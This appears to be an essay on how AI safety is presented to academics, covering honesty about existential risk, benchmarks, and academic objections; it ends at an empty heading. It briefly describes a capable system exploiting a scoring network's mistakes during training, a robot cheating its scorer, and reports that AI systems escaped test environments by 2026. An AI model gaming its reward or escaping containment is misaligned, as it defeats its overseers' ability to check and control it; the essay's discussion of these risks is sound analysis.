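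An academic who treats existing benchmarks as a list of what safety needs will also get a narrow view of the dangers. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) tested only for known risks, using prepared triggers such as fixed prompts. Only two looked for failures that nobody had anticipated. A product team can learn a lot from a list of known faults, but someone worried about loss of control also needs to know about failures that nobody has listed yet.

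### One student, two talks

Suppose a doctoral student who works on robustness hears a talk about neural networks that fail on unusual inputs. In one version, the speaker explains that hospitals, banks and carmakers need systems that keep working when the data looks unfamiliar. The student decides to study this question:

> How can a vision model recognise the photographs that current models get wrong?

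Her choice is sensible, because hospital scanners do produce odd images and she can measure and publish her progress using ImageNet-A, a benchmark of natural photographs that vision models often misclassify. But Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 97.9% between results on ImageNet-A and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark. Better vision models will therefore probably solve most of her problem whether or not she works on it.

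In the other version, the speaker gives the same examples and then adds the existential motive. Developers may have to rely on one network to score the work of another that is far more capable than any person. Training will push the capable system towards whatever gets a high score, including answers that exploit the scorer's mistakes. The speaker fears that people could permanently lose control of such a system. The student now asks something else:

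> How often does the scoring network approve a bad answer when another system is searching for its mistakes?

Imagine that the scorer wrongly approves one bad answer in a thousand. On an ordinary test it catches 99.9% of them, which looks excellent. During training, however, the other system might try 5,000 different bad answers. If the scorer's mistakes are independent of one another, the probability that at least one bad answer gets through is:

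1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Training then rewards that answer, so the system produces more answers like it. Halving the scorer's error rate only lowers the probability to about 92%. The student who heard the first talk can be satisfied with high average accuracy, because hospital images aren't chosen to exploit a network's weak points. After the second talk, she has to care about the worst mistake that a thorough search can find.

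General progress seems to help less with this kind of problem. Ren and colleagues also tested vision models against an attack that repeatedly makes tiny changes to an image until the model misclassifies it. Resistance to this attack correlated at −41.8% with ordinary accuracy. The attack differs from the pressure a more capable system would put on a scoring network, but both involve a search for errors.

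The speaker could have led her to the second question without mentioning extinction, since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* already describes a cleaning robot that cheats its scorer. The student changed her question because she heard about a different mechanism, which a technical talk can explain. This fits Hobbhahn's view that arguments matter more than what the field is called. Researchers with other motives can also end up doing the same work. Companies want models that resist jailbreaks because jailbreaks embarrass them, and the resulting methods may later help keep a dangerous system under control.

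The existential motive matters more once the project is under way. Say the student finds a cheap defence that stops every attack known today. This may be good enough for a company that can fix its product after each new attack, and she could reasonably write up the result and move on. But if she is worried about a permanent loss of control, she can't count on a chance to fix the system afterwards, so she has a reason to keep attacking her own defence. A speaker can't foresee every such decision in a three-year project, but a student who knows what the research is for can make them herself.

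### Reviewers and funders

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the boundaries of a field affect what its members read, whom they work with, and how they set standards for judging research. For example, a reviewer who thinks AI safety means dependable products might ask which product uses the student's scoring network and mark the paper down as artificial when she can't name one, but might praise her other project, ImageNet-A, for its obvious safety benefits. A funder with the same idea could spend a whole safety budget on problems that bigger models would have solved anyway.

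This is plausible, but nobody seems to have counted such decisions. An author can also state the goal in the paper's introduction, so reviewers don't need to have heard it in a talk. A reviewer who knows about the existential motive and thinks it silly could be harsher than one who has never heard of it.

There are also ways to improve reviewing without raising extinction. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new safety benchmark report its correlation with general capability. A reviewer can insist on this without having a view on extinction risk. Yu and colleagues want every benchmark to specify which risks it covers and which it leaves out. Of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed, only 72 specified the risks covered. Rules like these would have caught some of the mismatches in the student's case, though a low correlation with general capability doesn't prove that a project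 is relevant to loss of control.

### Do the errors last?

Hobbhahn wrote that confusion about the term usually didn't take long to clear up, and that the problem was quickly getting better. After some back and forth, people usually agreed that unintended effects were less crazy than they had first sounded. This is the best evidence that misunderstandings are harmless, but it comes from conversations in which he explained what he meant, and he could only correct the mistakes he noticed. Someone at a lecture who takes AI safety to mean better medical software will probably leave without the speaker finding out.

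That person may still hear about existential risk from someone else. A later commenter on Hobbhahn's post had noticed many more conference submissions on the subject, and the attack on Hugging Face was in the news in 2026. But people can know that some people fear losing control of AI without connecting that fear to the robustness talk they once heard. Also, a third of the experts in Field's survey knew little or nothing about the alignment problem.

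No published study appears to have followed academics over time to see whether a talk that omits existential risk leaves lasting misconceptions. Gates's follow-up with interviewees after five or six months comes closest, but all of them had heard the arguments for long-term risk. The claim that the errors last is therefore a conjecture, and the evidence for relabelling is mostly one man's observations.

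Relabelling would be fairly easy to study, because academics publish their work. Researchers could give randomly chosen departments a talk with or without the existential motive, then compare the attendees' papers from the two years before the talk with those from the two years after. If "safety" starts to appear in their abstracts while their methods and test data stay the same, they have probably relabelled their work. If such papers made up a larger share in the departments that didn't hear the motive, that would be the first direct evidence that leaving it out has a lasting negative effect.

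## Is it honest to leave existential risk out?

Some people who want more candour call it lying to leave existential risk out of a talk to academics about AI safety, while others consider it ordinary tact. They often have different acts in mind. In the usual sense, a person lies by saying something they believe to be false. A person can also deceive with true statements chosen to lead the listener to a false conclusion. But academics can also misunderstand a talk without the speaker having deceived them.

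### Four ways to leave it out

An ML researcher might study interpretability mainly because she fears that people will lose control of advanced AI, but also sincerely believe that her work could help hospitals.

A researcher who works on AI safety mainly because of existential risk can give a twenty-minute conference talk about a new method without saying why she chose the subject. This deceives nobody, because the audience doesn't expect a talk about methods to cover the speaker's reasons. But a slide headed "Why I work on this" that listed only uses in hospitals could mislead them. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners expect speakers to say as much as the conversation calls for, and draw conclusions from what is missing. The audience would probably assume that the list included her main reason.

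Her next grant application says that the project "addresses real systems, unlike speculative work on superintelligence". That may describe the project accurately, but it deceives the panel, because she wrote it to make them conclude that she isn't worried about superintelligence when she is. She could honestly have described only the benefits to hospitals, since funders mostly want to know what the work is good for.

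Suppose a student who is thinking of joining a professor's group asks her whether she worries about AI getting out of control. She says that the group cares about reliable systems, then starts talking about scholarships. Her reply is deceptive because it evades the question only if the student mistakes it for an answer. If she had said "I'd rather not get into that", the student would have known that she was holding something back. The student is also deciding whether to commit several years to the project, and a supervisor probably owes a recruit her main reasons for the work even if the recruit never asks.

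Finally, a reviewer asks why her method matters, and she replies, "Our motivation is the safety of medical software." She has given a false motive, which is a lie if she doesn't care about medical software at all and misleading if it is the least of her reasons. She could have written instead that the method would help engineers check medical software, which the reviewer can assess without knowing her motives.

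By these standards, Hobbhahn's habit of not mentioning existential risk until someone asked was not deceptive, provided he then answered frankly. Omission becomes deceptive when the speaker encourages a wrong conclusion or dodges the question.

### The charge of lying

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, take a much stricter view in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023). They say that too many of the safety researchers, investors and politicians they talked to about halting progress towards AGI thought a halt would be good but not feasible. These people thought that asking for one would make others take their modest proposals less seriously, so they would be tactical about what they said while avoiding outright lies. Leahy and Alfour reply that hiding your beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever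 your intentions.

This definition would cover the grant application, and perhaps even the conference talk, if the researcher could predict that her audience would assume she worries only about hospitals.

Leahy and Alfour also argue that silence harms other people. They were often told that they held a minority view, and they blamed this on people who privately agreed with them but publicly supported something milder. The same could happen in a university. About a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey put the risk at 25% or more. If a department of 20 matched that sample, about five members would hold this view, and each might think they were the only one. A doctoral student who spoke up would then seem to hold a much rarer view than she did.

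They expect the most from leaders and funders, because people with less status copy them. In a university that would mean professors, who also have more job security than students. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) makes a similar demand of people who would prefer a ban on AGI but work at AI companies.

Leahy and Alfour admit that honest people will suffer for it at first. They expect honesty to work in the long run if enough people join in, but they would require it even from someone who thought it increased the danger. Evidence that blunt speakers lose credibility therefore weakens their claim that honesty works, but not their claim that it is a duty.

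Many replies disputed the word "lying". A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post at the Effective Altruism Forum said that hiding a belief can mislead, but that most people wouldn't call it a lie and that the post used a loaded word in place of an argument. He added that supporting a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 as the more achievable goal, as long as they don't deny preferring $20. A reader on the Alignment Forum gave the example of taking iron supplements once a week. Not mentioning this predictably leaves people with a false belief, but nobody has a duty to announce it. The reader thought the post did not make clear what would create such a duty.

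Whether it is honest to leave out existential risk depends partly on the talk's topic. People come to a talk called "What is AI safety?" to learn what the field is for, so leaving out existential risk gives them a false answer. A talk about one interpretability method can omit it without misleading the audience in this way.

Others complained that Leahy and Alfour were guessing at people's beliefs when they claimed in the post that many in the field privately saw more than a 10% chance of everyone dying unless AGI progress stopped. One commenter, who knew several of the groups they had criticized, replied that many of these people thought other policies could bring the risk below 10%, so they were not hiding the belief that Leahy and Alfour attributed to them.

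Eli Tyre, who agreed with almost all of the post's content, thought that many policy advisers talked about AI-designed bioweapons while worrying more about an AI takeover. He did not consider this a lie, because they believed in the bioweapon risk too and leaving things unsaid is normal in politics. But he thought it would be a lie to play down the takeover risk when somebody asked about it directly.

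Even when someone is asked about the risk directly, people can disagree about whether the answer was honest. At a US Senate hearing, a senator asked Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND, about the risk from AGI and how soon it might matter. Matheny said he didn't know, then discussed measures that would be useful whether AGI was near or far. Some readers thought this misrepresented his views. Another pointed out that the senator's last question was about timing, so Matheny may have been unsure only about that. His critics were inferring what he privately believed, so they could not show that he had evaded the question. An academic who suspects a colleague of evasion will usually have the same difficulty.

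In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a former Conjecture employee agrees that people who hold back their full beliefs make it harder for everyone else to be honest, though she thinks "lying" and "cowardice" are the wrong words for this.

Alfour later gave another reason for bluntness in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), arguing that most laypeople and policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from AI, and that policy organisations worry too much about respectability because they wrongly see persuasion as the bottleneck. This argument applies less well to academics, because about 40% of the researchers Gates interviewed heard the main arguments in full and never accepted them.

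### Speaking without embarrassment

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks speakers often cause the dismissal they fear. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) argues that listeners are very good at picking up social cues. They will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to treat it as a serious and widely shared concern if the speaker does. An academic who apologises for "the science fiction part" of her talk may therefore bring about the dismissal she expected, and conclude that she should not have raised the risk.

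Soares uses "courage" to mean saying plainly what you think the main problem is, which you can do politely. He would call it cowardly to talk about terrorists using AI to make bioweapons if your real worry is superintelligence.

His evidence comes mostly from politics and publishing. At one dinner with an elected official, the boldest thing the other guests would say was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that a bigger worry was superintelligence wiping people out, in a process that could start within three years. Soares and Yudkowsky also asked about seven national security professionals to endorse their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

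But most people who work in AI, the group most like ML academics, declined to comment on the book. Soares had more success with people he could reach through a distant connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church. Both are distinguished academics, but neither would have to rethink his own research if Soares were right.

Soares acknowledged that his evidence was partly filtered, and some of it fits more than one explanation. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, to be more explicit about extinction. One drafter thought the veto proved Soares wrong, since the bill was already slightly too controversial. Soares thought politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary regulation of a new industry, and that a bill asking mainly for annual reports looked "fishy" coming from people who feared for everyone's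 lives. He conceded that each of them had taken the episode as support for what they already believed, so it couldn't show who was right.

In the comments, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't see it that way. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and find it harder to ask why they should believe the claim. Soares answered that he wasn't telling anyone to pretend. Shlegeris also argued that the dinner shows which beliefs politicians will accept, but little about how to express them. He attributed their new openness almost entirely to progress in AI. Soares replied that he had been getting a good reception since 2023.

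They also disagreed about how many people hold back. Soares thought that most people he had seen talking to officials lacked courage. He said hesitant speakers get caught up in whether the risk is 25% or 90%, and forget how reckless they think the whole situation is. Shlegeris said he knew nobody who lacked conviction in front of elected officials for that reason. Another commenter suspected that people sound uncertain because they expect their views to be unwelcome. None of them had counted, and no one in the exchange had figures for academics.

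The advice about manner probably applies at universities too, since professors also notice embarrassment. The advice to lean on authority is riskier. Soares suggests asking dismissive people what they know that Nobel laureates and the most cited researchers don't, but an ML professor may have an answer or may name an eminent sceptic. Confidence about the size of the risk is also likely to backfire, because 43% of the researchers in Field's survey said that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. One commenter's version of the advice suits academics better, which is to work out which claim you can defend without embarrassment and make that one. That claim could be as modest as saying that there is a real way for AI to cause an existential catastrophe and that society should do more about it.

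### The case for restraint

Every talk leaves out most of what the speaker believes. In a short talk, spending five minutes on extinction leaves less time for the research people came to hear about.

Many academics are also unsure about the risk. If a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 2% and studies robustness because the problems interest her, she doesn't misrepresent herself by leaving extinction out. A useful test is whether she would still do the project if she came to believe existential risk was zero. If she would drop it, but explains the work only by its benefits to hospitals, she leaves out her main reason.

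Uncertainty can also make blunt statements inaccurate. One of Soares's readers, who put the risk closer to 25% than 90%, said he could not honestly announce that AI development should stop. He would have to specify how, because some ways of stopping it might make things worse.

Climate scientists had a similar debate decades earlier. During the 1988 heat and drought in the United States, journalists linked the weather to global warming with few caveats. In *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider said he and his colleagues faced a "double ethical bind". Under the scientific method, they had to state every uncertainty, but they also wanted to prevent harm, and the media had little time for hedged statements.

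Schneider's best-known account of the bind comes from a 1989 interview in *Discover* magazine. He said scientists must include "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But reducing the risk of disastrous climate change takes public support, which requires media coverage. He said this meant scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements" and say little about their doubts. He thought no formula could resolve this conflict, and each scientist had to find "the right balance" between being effective and being honest. He added, "I hope that means being both."

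Critics often left out that last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further and attributed to Schneider the words "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which he had never said. Schneider replied that he had been complaining about a media culture that forces the choice on scientists. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and had himself compared the climate to dice on which global warming replaces some of the cold faces with warm ones. He also recommended publishing at every length, from editorials to books, so that anyone who heard the short version could find the caveats.

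A speaker who leaves out existential risk may be tempted to understate the danger rather than exaggerate it. On the blog RealClimate, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt called this a "reverse double ethical bind", in which scientists play down the consequences of climate change to keep the public engaged. He saw little evidence that they do this. He argued that it would make sense only if they thought the truth was demotivating and were willing to risk losing their credibility if they were found out. The 2021 paper that Hendrycks tailored to academics is at least one clear case of something similar in AI safety.

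Academics also have more time than Schneider's colleagues, who might get twenty seconds on television. Even that would be enough to say:

> I work on this mainly because I worry about losing control of far more capable systems. I put the chance of that ending in extinction at about 5%, and many of you would say less.

Lack of time is therefore a good reason to leave out the argument for existential risk, but not to conceal the motive in an hour-long seminar. Stating the motive only briefly does have a drawback, because it leaves no time to describe the mechanism that Hobbhahn thought sceptical listeners were missing.

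### When the listener finds out

Suppose a professor enjoys the interpretability researcher's talk, in which she mentions only hospitals, and a month later reads an essay in which she says she fears human extinction. He may wonder whether she mentioned hospitals just to win him over, and whether she was equally selective about her results. To him, innocent selection looks much like deception, so he may discount everything she said even if she never meant to mislead anyone.

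Discovery is fairly likely, because academics look one another up. If each of 40 listeners independently had a 5% chance of coming across the essay, the chance that at least one of them would is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

That listener may well tell the others. Similarly, Soares argues that an adviser who talks only about bioweapons this year uses up credibility she will need next year, when she wants to tell policymakers that everyone could die. Academics meet the same colleagues at conferences for decades, so the problem may be worse for them.

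Hobbhahn and Hendrycks both published their advice about framing online, so it is easy to find. Schneider's experience suggests that being open about the dilemma doesn't guarantee sympathy. When Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005) compared the shortened versions of his remark with the full version, the first commenter saw no substantial difference and thought even the full version supported unethical behaviour.

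Direct evidence on the cost of discovery is hard to find. The nearest experiments tested members of the public, and they measured other things:

- *Controversy matters* describes an experiment in which people thought a climate scientist was trying to persuade them even when the scientist only reported findings. Leaving out a motive may not stop an audience from suspecting one.
- In *When research is me-search*, people trusted a researcher somewhat more when the researcher disclosed being personally affected by the topic. The average rating was 4.92, compared with 4.66 for a researcher who was not affected (d = 0.33, a fairly small effect). There was no clear difference in how credible they expected the researcher's findings to be.
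- *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* found that people did not trust balanced messages less than one-sided ones, though some other experiments have found that presenting conflicting evidence reduces credibility.

These results suggest that a speaker can disclose a personal stake or admit uncertainty without necessarily losing trust. But a personal connection to a topic is much less controversial than a fear of extinction, and none of these comparisons tested what happens when people discover a motive that a scientist had kept from them. Discovering one could plausibly make listeners discount what they heard before, but the size of this effect is unknown, and so is whether it outweighs the credibility a speaker might lose by being candid at the start.

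Schneider's advice to publish at every length offers the researcher some protection with little effort. She could put a link to her essay on the last slide. The professor might still dislike what he read, but he would have little reason to think she had hidden it from him.

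## Why do some academics object to the existential-risk framing itself?

Some academics object to describing extinction as a central concern of AI safety. Participants in the debate about candour accept that description and disagree only about when to mention extinction. The objectors think that talk of extinction excludes colleagues, draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, rests on made-up numbers, or promotes the interests of particular funders and movements. Several still consider existential risk a legitimate research subject, but dispute how much of the field it should define.

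### Does it shut people out?

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wrote their *Nature Machine Intelligence* review of the safety literature to challenge the idea that AI safety is mainly about extinction. They thought this idea could exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons and persuade the public that safety matters only in extreme scenarios. They also thought it could lead people who don't believe the predictions of extinction to resist safety measures they would otherwise have accepted.

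Their search of Web of Science and Scopus produced 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by tracing citations from 11 influential papers. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use. That left 383, about one in seven.

*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), an article about the review for policy readers, says that only a very small fraction of the reviewed papers dealt explicitly with extinction. Roughly two thirds proposed or tested concrete remedies. When Kasirzadeh and Gyevnar mapped which words appeared together in titles and abstracts, they found four clusters: social concerns such as trust and accountability, safe reinforcement learning, the reliability of classifiers, and attacks on neural networks. Each has a counterpart in older kinds of engineering. Keeping a learning robot within set limits, for example,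 is close to what control engineers have always done. They concluded that AI safety is best seen as a new branch of safety engineering, which has room for people with many different motives.

The best reply is that published papers are poor evidence of why people wrote them. The 11 papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh started from include "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which deliberately set existential risk aside, and "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", which discussed the control of superintelligent systems at length but mentioned a threat to humanity only in a quotation. If many researchers had worried about extinction and left it out to suit academic readers, the literature would look much as it does in the review. Such omissions can't account for all 383 papers, since few people who study mislabelled data are likely to be privately worried about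 extinction. So the review supports the claim that much safety research has nothing to do with existential risk, but it doesn't measure whether talk of extinction drives anyone away.

Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that today's fixes will not work on superintelligent systems. She points out that early aircraft inspections grew into strict airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. But investigators can learn from a plane crash because the rest of the world survives it. People who fear a permanent loss of control think humanity may be unable to learn from the most important AI failure.

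Neither researcher wants the subject dropped. Their follow-up, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), describes four ways people in AI safety and AI ethics deal with the tensions between them: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. The researchers favour critical bridging, focusing on problems that can connect the two groups.

### Does it distract from present harms?

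In June 2023, shortly after the extinction statement, *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The linguist Emily Bender made a similar complaint, listing discrimination, surveillance, data theft and the exploitation of workers among the real harms.

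Three AI researchers affiliated with Mila, a research institute in Montreal, explained that year how the distraction might work. A politician remembers only a few points from a meeting about AI, and if one of them is extinction, it takes the place of something like "current models show bias and you should not use them in mortgage calculations". The researchers also feared that warnings about the power of future models would lead companies to overestimate present ones and use them for jobs they can't do. They objected to making existential risk a global priority, like climate change, that every government and researcher must attend to. They did not object to research on it or deny that AI could do grave harm.

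*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into separate causal claims. One version is true only if talk of extinction increased hype and investment, and these in turn led people to neglect present harms. The paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the resulting rush to build AI made more people worry about extinction.

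*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested one part of this objection, that talk of existential risk draws individuals' attention away from present harms. In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which continued to worry them more than catastrophe did. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

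The sample was large enough for this to mean something. If the three experiments were equal in size and each had four groups, there would have been about 900 people per group. The smallest difference between two such groups that researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting is:

2.8 × √(2/900) ≈ 0.13 standard deviations

A substantial drop in concern about bias or misinformation would almost certainly have shown up, although a very small one could have gone unnoticed.

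But Hoes and Gilardi studied members of the public, and the critics are at least as worried about institutions. A person can become more afraid of one thing without becoming less afraid of another, but a department with one post to fill has to choose between a specialist in algorithmic bias and a specialist in alignment. A funder with a fixed budget has the same problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas make documented harms harder to see.

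Others deny that the two concerns compete. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the experiments as one example of a general pattern. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make an existential catastrophe more likely by worsening other dangers. For instance, if AI-generated falsehoods left a society unable to agree on basic facts, it might respond badly to a pandemic. On this view, someone who studies misinformation may be helping to reduce existential risk whether or not they think about it.

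*Big Bang, Low Bar*, by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticises the *Nature* editorial for overlooking a basic principle of risk management, that the worse a possible failure would be, the more unlikely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. An editor who thinks extinction improbable therefore still has to show that it is improbable enough to ignore. This is a good reply to the demand that people stop talking about extinction, but a weaker one to someone who only wants most of the money to go elsewhere. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* takes roughly that position, recommending that most time and energy go to urgent risks while making sure that policymakers understand the existential one.

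### Where do the probabilities come from?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction have no sound basis. The public learned of these estimates in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) mentions estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes much more.

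They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there is no such record for extinction from AI. We can't infer from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people will lose control of a superintelligent system. The second is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroid impacts because they know how the frequency falls with size and have observed thousands of small impacts. Nobody has such a theory for AI.

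The remaining basis for a risk estimate is personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median estimate was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among people with a strong record in forecasting other events, the median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them said 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

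A good track record can't settle who is right, because it says little about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they predict. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%. The second forecaster would call a one-in-a-million danger a one-in-a-hundred danger, but ordinary scoring would hardly penalise this. If ε is the lowest probability the second forecaster will give, the number of predictions needed to tell them apart grows as:

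1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score, and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score

With ε = 0.01, that is about a hundred million predictions under one common scoring rule and a trillion under the other. These figures assume that the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, their scores differ only on the rare events, and roughly 100,000 predictions would be enough. That is still far more than anyone is likely to make, so the conclusion holds.

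Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people often go into AI believing it will change the world, and because a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause within the safety community. One of the Mila researchers compared surveys of these estimates to asking palaeontologists what colour an extinct dinosaur was. Averaging their guesses would look scientific but add no knowledge, because nobody knows the answer.

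The obvious response is that if nobody can tell a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk, nobody can rely on the lower figure either. One reader pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call restrictions on AI development "likely to increase x-risk", which is also a forecast about a unique event. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. The reader agreed, but thought the policies should also be good enough if the risk is high. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which Bengio co-wrote, avoids much of the difficulty by treating severity and probability separately.

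Another reply is that probabilities make people accountable, because others can check who predicts AI progress well. An employee of the forecasting website Metaculus argues this in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, and adds that probabilities can complement scenarios and descriptions in words. Such checks work for predictions that are settled within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that these forecasts are useful, but doubt that skill at predicting benchmark scores carries over to predicting extinction.

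Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using forecasts of extinction in government policy, where officials may restrict people's freedom and have to justify it to citizens who disagree. They accept such forecasts in academic work, as long as forecasters explain their methods. They strongly disagree with the 2023 extinction statement but call it "admirably blunt" for leaving out numbers. In later work they describe AI as a "normal technology" that will take decades to transform society, so they now reject the argument for extinction risk as well as the probability estimates.

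### Whose interests does it serve?

The most hostile academic objection comes from *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven connected movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI go back to Anglo-American eugenics, and that eugenicist attitudes such as racism and ableism remain widespread among people trying to build it. In their view, this produces systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and benefiting humanity helps the builders avoid accountability.

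Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers test a product against its intended use, but AGI is supposed to do almost anything, so nobody can specify what to test. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because they can develop safety procedures for those.

The history can't show whether the danger is real, because people with bad values can still notice a genuine hazard. People can also worry about extinction without belonging to these movements, as the online comment about ARCHES pointed out. The engineering argument may even support the people it is used against, because if nobody can test an all-purpose system properly, there is reason to fear what it might do. Some of those who fear extinction also want companies to stop trying to build AGI. Their disagreement with Gebru and Torres is over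 whether such a system could ever be powerful enough to threaten everyone.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) focuses more on how people come to hold these beliefs. It examines four ways the field develops and spreads its ideas: online communities and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. According to the abstract of a talk on this research at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, the field's culture fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and outsiders need to understand this to evaluate the claims.

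This could mislead a student who reads about existential risk on a forum, gets career advice from an organisation that takes it seriously, enters an essay competition and wins a grant. She may think four independent groups have confirmed that the problem is important, when they may share the same funders and have read the same few books. Transformer describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own institutions outside universities, and suggests that they may have given up some of academia's strengths by doing so.

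But every academic field also trains its own members and decides what to reward, so these methods don't show that a belief is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor, who recommend the work by Ahmed and colleagues, say that nobody should reject a view just because its supporters ignore scientific convention, and that nobody owes those supporters deference either. An academic can follow both rules by asking for the argument and checking it.

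### A sceptic who asked for the mechanism

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Coursera and former head of Google Brain, responded to the extinction statement in *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter to his newsletter's readers. He wrote that he didn't understand how AI could cause extinction, and he quoted several sceptics, including Bender. But he also said that he deeply respected Hinton and Bengio and felt ethically obliged to keep an open mind, and he promised to talk to people who were worried and report back. According to Analytics India Magazine, he and Hinton agreed in one conversation that AI researchers needed to reach a consensus, as climate scientists had.

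In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* (2023), Andrew Ng described arguments he had heard that somebody might use AI to make a biological weapon, or that AI might wipe out humanity through inattention, as humans have wiped out other species. He found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they amounted to "it could happen". He said he could not disprove them, just as he could not prove that radio signals from Earth won't lead hostile aliens here. He also wrote that some school students were becoming wary of AI because they didn't want to contribute to human extinction. He had heard about these students through a company backed by his own investment firm.

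Ng also claimed that some people had a financial interest in spreading fear, including large companies that would like regulators to suppress free, open-source competitors. Hinton publicly disagreed, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, and Ng's explanation fits him poorly because he had given up his job at Google. Ng's own investments give him a reason to prefer light regulation, so an argument from motives can be used just as easily against the sceptics.

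The answers Ng reported describe an outcome or compare AI to something else, but don't explain the steps that would lead to that outcome. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a New Scientist article by a researcher with ten years in the field, uses much the same comparison with other species. It attributes colleagues' scepticism mainly to culture and history, and says they often don't know the arguments. But Ng had looked for the arguments, and a comparison was part of what he got. Instrumental convergence at least supplies a step that a critic can examine, but Ng didn't mention whether anyone had explained it to him.

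Explaining each step of the existential-risk argument doesn't guarantee agreement. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) disputes every step, from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to a lethal conflict of goals. Disagreements about individual steps compound. Someone who gives each of three steps a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets an overall probability of 0.6³ ≈ 22%, while someone who gives each 20% gets 0.8%.

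By August 2026, AI systems had escaped from their test environments, and Hinton pointed to these incidents at a conference in Las Vegas. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Ng acknowledged the cybersecurity risks but rejected the story of AI as "a separate species that could take over the world". He said that AI companies were often behind the fearmongering, and that people would keep an important advantage over AI for many decades because they know so much more about their own situations. A more detailed account of the escapes probably wouldn't settle the disagreement, because Hinton sees them as early signs of something worse, while Ng sees a security problem in a tool that will remain limited.

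### What the objections ask of a speaker

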